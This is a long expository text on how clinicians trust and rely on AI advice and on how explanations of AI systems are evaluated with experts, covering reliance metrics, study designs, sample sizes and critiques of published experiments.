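*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that a system will serve a person well when something is at stake. *Trustworthiness* is how far the system deserves that trust for a particular task. *Reliance* is behaviour, so an observer can see it without asking anyone how they feel. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice.

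Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Take a radiologist who uses a pneumothorax classifier:

- The hospital buys new X-ray machines, and the classifier becomes less accurate on their images. Nobody tells the radiologist, who trusts it as much as before and follows it as often. The system is less trustworthy, and her over-reliance has grown although she has changed nothing.
- After an impressive demonstration she trusts the classifier more. She still reads every film first, and keeps her own diagnosis as often as before when the two disagree.
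- On a night shift with forty films waiting, she accepts outputs she would normally check. Her reliance has risen, but her opinion of the classifier hasn't.

A doctor who accepted every output of a classifier would never under-rely on it, but would over-rely on it every time it was wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives a non-medical example of reliance without trust. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

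### Whether an explanation should raise trust

Many people who build or study medical AI want explanations to raise trust because they see distrust as the obstacle to adoption. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) start from this concern in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. They interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a new patient. The psychologists trusted the model more when the display listed features for and against a prediction, much as they would weigh a case themselves, and when it showed how uncertain the prediction was. They trusted it only for low-risk uses, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted continuing data on its performance.

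Been Kim holds that an explanation should help people find out when a system is unsafe, which is a different test of success from whether it raises trust. A developer who kept only the explanations that raised trust would discard a saliency map that exposed the classifier's reliance on chest drains, and might keep a plausible one that hid it.

Kelly and colleagues also accept that trust should be appropriate, not as high as possible. They distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches what the expert expects, from *extrinsic* trust, which comes from tests or a good record. Explanations mainly affect intrinsic trust, which is therefore only as sound as the explanation is faithful. Extrinsic trust can also be misplaced, because a model's good record at one hospital may not carry over to another.

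### Two rates instead of one average

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by asking people to decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then calculate two rates:

correct switching = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

correct resistance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

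They call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They leave out cases where the advice confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

In the following invented example, a doctor goes through 30 cases in which she and the model disagree, and a similar set with an explanation added:

| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
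|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (20 cases) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (10 cases) | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| Correct in the end (30 cases) | 19 (63%) | 20 (67%) |

With the explanation, the expert gave one more correct answer. Under-reliance fell from eight cases to four, but over-reliance rose from three to six, so she has become more willing to follow the model whether it is right or wrong. A study that reported only accuracy would show a slight improvement and miss this change.

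The net gain also depends on the mix of cases. With 10 cases where the doctor should switch to the model's answer and 20 where the doctor should refuse it, the same rates would give two more correct switches and six fewer correct refusals, a net loss of four correct decisions. An explanation that helped slightly at one hospital could therefore do harm at another where the model makes more mistakes. The two errors also may not be equally serious, since putting a drain into a healthy chest and missing a collapsed lung harm patients in different ways.

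In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only a classifier's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it most according to LIME. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for which half its verdicts were wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was.

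Correct switching was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them. Correct resistance hardly differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. Participants' trust ratings were also similar, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that the explanation had no effect. However, the participants were lay people who did little better than chance on their own, so most of them lacked the expertise to check the highlighted words.

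*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the invented example, comparing explanations that include similar cases with other kinds. People who saw similar cases were more likely to correctly switch to the AI's answer than people who saw only feature attributions, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the fall in resistance could be anywhere from 1% to almost 25%.

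In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

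Researchers measure reliance in different ways. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some report reliance on good and bad advice separately, while others add the two figures, divide one by the other or treat them as a pair. Suppose a doctor and a model are both wrong at first, and the doctor then finds the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares how different schemes classify this case. One counts it as appropriate reliance, another as "beneficial under-reliance", and the scheme that uses Schemmer and colleagues' two rates has no category for it. Under that last scheme, an explanation that exposed an error shared by doctor and model would get no credit.

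The two-step procedure may change the result. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it, whereas one who sees the film and the model's output together may never form an independent opinion. The procedure suits an experiment, but a hospital would have to change how its staff work to collect the same figures.

### What raises trust ratings

Trust ratings often respond to things that have little to do with accuracy. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to judge 16 vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations. The descriptions varied eight things about an AI system and its use. The estimated effects on trust included:

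| What the description varied | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Familiarity of the interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement within the team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

By these figures, calling a system explainable increased trust about six times as much as saying it was more accurate. A familiar screen or a colleague's approval doesn't make a model's output more likely to be correct, although approval from colleagues who have checked the model against their own patients would be good evidence of its accuracy.

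These comparisons depend on how much the descriptions varied each item. A change in accuracy from 85% to 90%, for example, is a smaller step than a change from no explanation to a full one. Ríos-Díaz also calculates that signals about the process, such as explainability and supervision, made up 80.3% of the total effect, and signals about outcomes made up 19.7%. Five of the eight items concerned the process, so process signals would have made up 62.5% even if every item had mattered equally.

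*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026) reports interviews with six health professionals and a questionnaire that 41 completed. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trust a system, but they still wanted explanations. People asked for a ranking may name what they think ought to matter, so their ratings of a description may better reveal what actually sways them. The sample is also too small to establish how health professionals in general would rank these factors.

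Studies that showed clinicians a working tool suggest a weaker link between explanations and trust. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using four versions of a tool that gave different amounts of explanation. Their trust did not differ significantly between versions, but it rose overall after they used the tool. Using the tool may have increased trust more than the explanations did.

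Decisions can improve even when trust falls. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compares AI displays with the Centor score, a simple checklist that clinicians already use for sore throats. Clinicians rated their trust at 4.95 with the checklist, 4.62 with an AI display that showed each feature's contribution, and 4.65 with one that showed the AI's performance figures. A developer who chose by trust ratings would have kept the checklist. Clinicians' higher trust in the checklist fits the Spanish finding about familiarity.

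### Why a rating of a vignette is not behaviour

Vignettes often describe an AI system without giving the reader specific advice to accept or reject, which leaves nothing to over-rely on. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which examines patients' reactions, lists this among the limitations of its vignettes, which did not specify the AI's output or whether it agreed with the physician. They also lacked the complexity of a real consultation.

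Ratings also have no consequences for anyone. A clinician who gives a described system six out of seven has not had to decide whether to override it while a patient is getting worse. People who read 16 similar descriptions may also notice and respond to details that change between them, which they might miss on a ward.

Vignettes can record some behaviour if they include specific advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted or rejected an AI recommendation in each of 21 cases and separately rated their trust. This lets researchers check whether trust and acceptance correlate. The patients are fictional, but accepting a wrong recommendation is still an observable mistake.

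When researchers have compared how much people say they rely on an AI system with what they do, the two have matched only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so self-reports explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who reported relying on the system more also used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. They may have consulted the explanations instead of checking the evidence, although a correlation cannot establish that.

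### Doctors who kept following wrong labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, observed the behaviour of 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

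The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery in both experiments. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | True effectiveness |
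|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from an average of 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, but from only three of the others. If they had treated all 30, about seven more would have recovered. In the second experiment, they gave a useless drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients and concluded that it worked.

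Following the labels also made them look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. In the second experiment recovery did not depend on treatment, so following the labels could not make them look right in this way. But the physicians left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that those patients recovered just as often as treated ones. A hospital that withholds treatment on a model's advice could have the same difficulty when it reviews its own results.

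In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians to rate how reliable the classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5. Physicians who gave high ratings did not follow the labels noticeably more than those who gave low ones, so the ratings would not have predicted which physicians would over-rely on the labels.

The experiments are limited evidence of how doctors would behave in hospitals. The physicians came from an online recruitment platform, which relied on their word that they were doctors. They had no medical history to draw on and no hint that the system might be unreliable, so it was reasonable to start by following the labels. No comparison group received labels from another source. The team had found the same pattern in a similar experiment with members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. The physicians may therefore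 have been deferring to a label rather than to AI in particular. They also saw no explanations, so the experiments don't show whether a reason for each label would have made them more or less suspicious.

### Showing how the system did on similar cases

A display can show how often the model was right about similar cases instead of explaining why it produced an output. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this to physicians and designers of clinical software. It cites a controlled study of 272 participants in which information about similar cases improved decisions, while stating overall accuracy did not.

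The participants in the original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were American adults recruited online, not clinicians. They guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. The researchers chose this task partly because it needed no expert knowledge. Each participant judged 40 people and learned after every answer whether it was right. The model's predictions were correct for 80% of them.

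| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The model's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, getting one or two more answers right out of 40. Confidence scores worked at least as well as similar cases, which readers would not expect from the later paper's title.

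To find similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict where the main model would go wrong. Each branch ended in a group of people with similar details, and the display showed the share of that group the model had got right. The tree was only 66% accurate at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the display could mislead, and the researchers made sure that it sometimes did. The figure served as a warning for about half of the model's wrong answers, where it was below 80%, but it was above 80% for the rest.

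Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, participants had about 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when the figure was low and about 88% higher odds when it was high. Confidence scores also lowered the odds when they were low and raised them when they were high, nearly tripling them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. That is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which those were the situations where the information did harm. It may have done less harm than the confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

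The later paper also suggests that people learn how far to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the model. But people who saw only the model's answers had the same exposure and hardly improved. The study did not test feature attributions or any other explanation of why the model gave an answer, so it cannot show that information about similar cases works better than such explanations.

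Showing experts how accurate a model is on similar cases can still help with some of the failures that explanations miss. A radiologist looking at a film without a chest drain would benefit from knowing that the pneumothorax classifier had done much worse on such films, and she would not need to understand how the classifier works. But if the software grouped films by age and sex instead of by whether they showed a drain, the accuracy figure on her screen might be falsely reassuring.

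Experts may also find a record of the model's mistakes on similar cases more acceptable than other uses of past cases. The Colorado screeners rejected a display of similar families, but this record would use past families to judge the model, not the family being screened. No one in that project tried it, and the screeners might still have asked what made two families similar.

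## How to test an explanation with real experts

Researchers rarely test explanations of AI models with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 reported a test with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

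The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed an abstract that said only "we tested the system with twelve radiologists", and it left out workshop papers. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), in which about one paper in five included a test with users.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable. Studies also often left out experts. In *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, at least 61.8% of the studies used lay people and only 8.8% used domain experts. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) found a larger share, with 29 of 79 end-user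 studies focused on domain experts.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, real experts do their real task or a shortened version of it. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without human participants.

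Suppose a team wants to test saliency maps for a pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains:

- *No people.* A program greys out the highlighted region of each film and measures how far the output falls. The map highlights the drain and the output falls sharply, so the map gets a high score.
- *Ordinary people on a simplified task.* Online workers see films with their maps and guess the classifier's output. They soon learn that a highlighted tube means "pneumothorax", and guess well without knowing what a pneumothorax is.
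- *Experts on the real task.* Radiologists diagnose films with the classifier's advice, some with the maps and some without, and the team counts their mistakes. The maps help only if radiologists catch more of the classifier's errors or work faster.

The same map could do well on the first two tests and make no difference to the radiologists, perhaps because they have no time to look at it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim see a use for every level of testing. A test without people is cheap and suits a method that is still immature, but someone first has to show that the formula used to score explanations tracks something people need. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure. To support a claim that an explanation helps doctors diagnose, researchers should observe doctors using it to make diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing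 the explanation with one from another person, which is a demanding baseline.

### What a proxy task missed

Guessing the model's output is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on such a task predict results on the real one. They showed online workers 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong about a quarter of them. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI supposedly recognised. Every participant who got explanations saw both kinds.

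In the proxy task, 183 people were told the fat content and guessed the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with explanations.

| Result | Guessing the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
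| Correct on the AI's errors, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct on the AI's errors, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A developer who used only the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well. In the actual task, people caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals than when shown ingredient lists, yet they preferred the lists, so their ratings would have misled the developer too. The proxy group happened to prefer similar meals, but their accuracy would not have justified that choice.

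Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the results differ because nobody can guess an AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore the explanation. They suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to think through, so people accepted the AI's advice instead. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The participants were lay people judging food, so the experiments show that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often it would mislead with doctors.

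### What each arm of a study shows

A test of an explanation needs at least three arms: no AI, AI without an explanation, and AI with an explanation. Each arm is a group of people, or a set of cases, assigned to one of these conditions.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No AI and AI without an explanation | The effect of the advice |
| AI without and with an explanation | The effect of the explanation |
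| No AI and AI with an explanation | Both effects together |

In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with both advice and explanations. Most of the gain came from the advice. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people who had its explanations did no better than if they had copied every answer.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Without the prediction-only arm, readers might have credited the map with the whole six-point gain.

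A fourth arm with placebo explanations can show whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) included two placebos in a study of three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, 500 in each arm. Genuine explanations listed the six most important features according to SHAP, LIME or a third method. One placebo listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

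| What the analysts saw | Correct | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and the model's score | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Score and a genuine explanation | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Score and random features | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Genuine explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving accuracy or revenue, and did no better than the placebos. The analysts rated the quality of the information in the placebos much lower, but their decisions hardly changed. They felt sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with genuine explanations, compared with 24% with only the score.

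These comparisons are weaker because all three analysts worked in the same order, first with the payment details, then with the score added, then with the explanations. Practice could therefore explain some of why they got faster with the score, though it would not explain why they slowed down when they got the explanations.

### Keeping the task realistic

The same analysts had taken part in an earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which supported using explanations. In that study, the analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several details to match the analysts' normal work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as in reality, instead of half as in the earlier study. Analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, which the earlier study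 had not allowed.

They also changed the main outcome from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. The score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points but barely reduced the loss, because the analysts mainly rejected fewer honest customers, and rejecting one costs the retailer less than approving a fraud. In a test with radiologists, the equivalent would be to weigh a missed pneumothorax more heavily than a false alarm. A study should also record how long decisions take, and count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

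### Cases where the advice is wrong

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they include some wrong advice and know which advice is wrong. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight patient cases, always with correct advice, so a physician who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. The team gave only correct advice because they feared that a wrong answer among so few cases would convince participants that the adviser was incompetent.

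Other researchers include a high share of errors. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one in 8 of 16 cases. This produces plenty of errors to study, but the overall accuracy then describes a much worse tool than most hospitals would buy. Researchers can correct for this by weighting the results:

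accuracy in use = (1 − e) × accuracy when the AI is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

Here e is the AI's real error rate. In the meal experiment, people shown similar meals were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 63% when it was wrong. People shown ingredient lists were right 81% and 48% of the time. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, overall accuracy is about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, accuracy is about 77% with similar meals and 78% with ingredient lists. The gap between 78% and 81% could be due to chance, so this is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, although they may check less.

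What participants know about the mix of cases also matters. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, researchers told participants that the set contained more cancers than usual, but not how many more.

### Real and simulated explanations

In the study by Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist wrote all the advice and drew the arrows on the films. The team told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. Simulating the AI lets researchers fully control the errors and makes it easy to keep the advice identical in every arm.

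The drawback is that a radiologist's arrow points to the right place, while a real saliency map may highlight a drain or half the chest. For this reason, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 19 studies that used a simulated AI. That seems right for a review of working methods. Simulated arrows can show whether physicians would benefit from accurate arrows, which is worth knowing before anyone builds the software. But a hospital that wants to buy a tool needs a test that uses the tool's own explanations.

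### Finding out why

Accuracy figures do not show why an explanation failed, so researchers can ask participants to think aloud while they work, as the American judges did.

Thinking aloud may also change how people work. When 11 people, mainly graduate students, did the actual meal task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Most people in the proxy task had the same preference, but most of those who did the actual task silently did not. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants study the explanations more closely. The group was small and differed from the online workers in other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

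There is still good reason to keep think-aloud studies separate from studies that measure decisions. A team could ask a few experts to think aloud, fix what confuses them, and then measure the decisions of other experts who work in silence. Interviews can come at the end. The fraud analysts said afterwards that they would rather have the software use the explanations to rearrange the screen, so they didn't have to scan every detail of a payment.

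The experts who helped design an explanation should not be the only ones to test it. Suh and colleagues cite research in which domain experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped create.

### How many experts a study needs

Suppose radiologists are right in 70% of cases with an AI's advice, and a team wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 80%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent judgements in each arm is then

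n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, split between the two directions, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The middle term measures how much right and wrong answers vary by chance. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. For example, the team would need about 900 judgements per arm to detect a rise from 80% to 85%.

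Fifteen radiologists who read 20 films each would supply 300 judgements, but these would not be independent, because a skilled reader tends to be right more often on all 20. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect, by which researchers multiply the sample size:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases per reader, and ρ is the correlation between one reader's judgements. ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20, and the variances in the study by Gaube and colleagues imply about 0.12 for physicians reading chest films. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 cases, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. The team therefore needs about 841 judgements in each arm, which takes 43 radiologists per arm, or 129 for all three.

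Giving each radiologist more films reduces the number of radiologists needed only up to a point. With 100 films each, the team would still need 32 radiologists per arm, and it would need at least 29 however many films each one read.

Over-reliance is harder to measure, because only the cases with wrong advice count. If five of the 20 films come with wrong advice, the design effect falls to 1.4, but each radiologist supplies only five useful judgements. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in how often they reject wrong advice would take 82 radiologists per arm.

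Ignoring the correlation between answers from the same person can make a chance result look like a real effect. When Buçinca and colleagues compared accuracy with and without explanations, they appear to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If ρ were 0.1, with 24 answers per person, the design effect would be 3.3, and the rise in accuracy from 68% to 74% could easily be due to chance. Their comparison between explanations showing similar meals and explanations listing ingredients doesn't have this problem, because it compares each person's results with both types.

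Radiology researchers often compare each reader with themselves in the same way. In the lung cancer study, readers saw half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped after a month, when they were less likely to remember the cases. If an explanation helped every radiologist equally, 14 radiologists who each read 20 films with it and 20 without could replace the two groups of 43. The study would need more radiologists if the explanation helped some much more than others. One weakness of this design for testing explanations is that a radiologist who learns from a saliency map that the classifier relies on drains will still know it when she reads without the map.

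Results can vary with the cases as well as the readers. The data from Gaube and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.22 between different physicians' judgements of the same case, and their analysis covered only six cases. A result from six cases may not hold for others, however many physicians read them. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* presents software that calculates the sample size for studies with several readers and many cases.

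### Why most studies are smaller

Ud Din and colleagues found a median of 10 clinicians per study across 51 studies of explanations for medical images. If 10 clinicians split into two groups and read 20 cases each, the study could reliably detect only a very large improvement, roughly from 70% to 95%. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is little evidence of whether the explanation works.

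Experts have little time and are expensive to pay. Gaube and colleagues planned for 128 radiologists but got only 106, even though they recruited through hospitals across the United States and Canada and kept the task to about 15 minutes. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size. About two-thirds drew conclusions about people or users in general, and most of those had not justified their sample size.

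A small study can be useful if its aim is modest. Eight judges were enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding, though not to estimate how common it is among judges.

### What students and online workers can stand in for

Lay people are adequate substitutes for experts when the task needs no special knowledge, or only knowledge that researchers can teach quickly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) uses artificial images that nobody has seen before, so online workers can become experts on them within minutes. The workers watch three short training videos, and the study excludes those who fail a test twice. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) describes an experiment that taught computer science students, but not doctors, to tell male butterflies from female ones. This made the students the experts and the doctors the lay people, while a medical task reversed the roles. Such designs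 help separate the effect of knowing a subject from the effect of belonging to a profession.

A few minutes of training cannot give online workers the experience an expert gains over years of practice. Testing with online workers could reveal that a table of hypothetical blood values is easy to misread, as it was for some of the German professionals. But it could not show whether a radiologist would recognise a highlighted drain as a consequence of the diagnosis, or would abandon a correct diagnosis because of a plausible explanation. Medical students know some of the same facts as radiologists, but they have less experience of disagreeing with advice and being right.

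*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* recommends repeating earlier studies with different groups of users and reporting participants' education, role and years of experience. A team with a small budget could first use online workers to find confusing labels and layouts, saving radiologists' time for comparing diagnoses with and without the explanation.

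## What experiments with clinicians have found

Most published studies of explanations for medical images report good results. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated such explanations. Wherever researchers had measured an outcome directly, the review recorded whether it got better or worse:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
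| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses and other decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, any rise in trust counts as an improvement, whether or not the system was trustworthy. The last row has only six studies because few researchers tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

The counts also give a study of four clinicians as much weight as a study of 45. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, and some of those eight had discouraging results. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse with detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays in their normal work, and did not change their diagnoses. If they also ignored the predictions, the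 result is weak evidence about heat maps in particular.

### Gains that may come from the advice

The review counts a result as positive if clinicians made better decisions than in a baseline condition, which could be either AI without an explanation or no AI. If the baseline was no AI, the improvement may come from the AI's advice alone. The trial of 35 neurosurgeons is counted as positive, but the saliency map accounted for only a small part of the improvement, and that part was not statistically significant. When the saliency map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

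A news article from October 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), has the same problem. It reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding inside the skull. An earlier abstract of the trial, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), describes the design. Each participant read the same 50 CT scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

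That design can separate the effect of the annotations from that of the advice, but the article's main figure, an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy, does not. It compares annotated advice with no AI, and covers only scans on which the advice was correct. If a clinician is right in 80% of cases without help, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 7.36, which corresponds to being right in 88% of cases. Yesil gives figures for only one comparison with plain predictions, a rating of usefulness, which was slightly higher with annotations.

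According to the abstract, annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed. The annotations may have helped, but the odds ratio cannot show how much.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the model's estimate. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had treated as similar to the one being judged. The idea is that a fetus that looks like other 30-week fetuses is probably about 30 weeks old.

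| What the clinicians had | Average error |
|---|---|
| The image alone | 23.5 days |
| The image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| The image, the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimate clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations could easily be due to chance, and since everyone saw the explanations last, practice may account for part of the improvement. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. They may have found it hard to know when to defer to the model, because sonographers normally measure a fetus and have no training in judging its age by eye.

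To see how far the model influenced them, the team calculated what researchers call the weight of advice:

weight = (new estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she then changes her answer to 213, the weight she gave the model's estimate is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

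Individual results varied widely around these averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Some participants became more accurate with explanations, and others became less accurate.

Participants who rated the explanations as helpful were more likely to improve. But they gave these ratings afterwards. Nothing the team knew beforehand, such as participants' age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used that information to decide who should see explanations.

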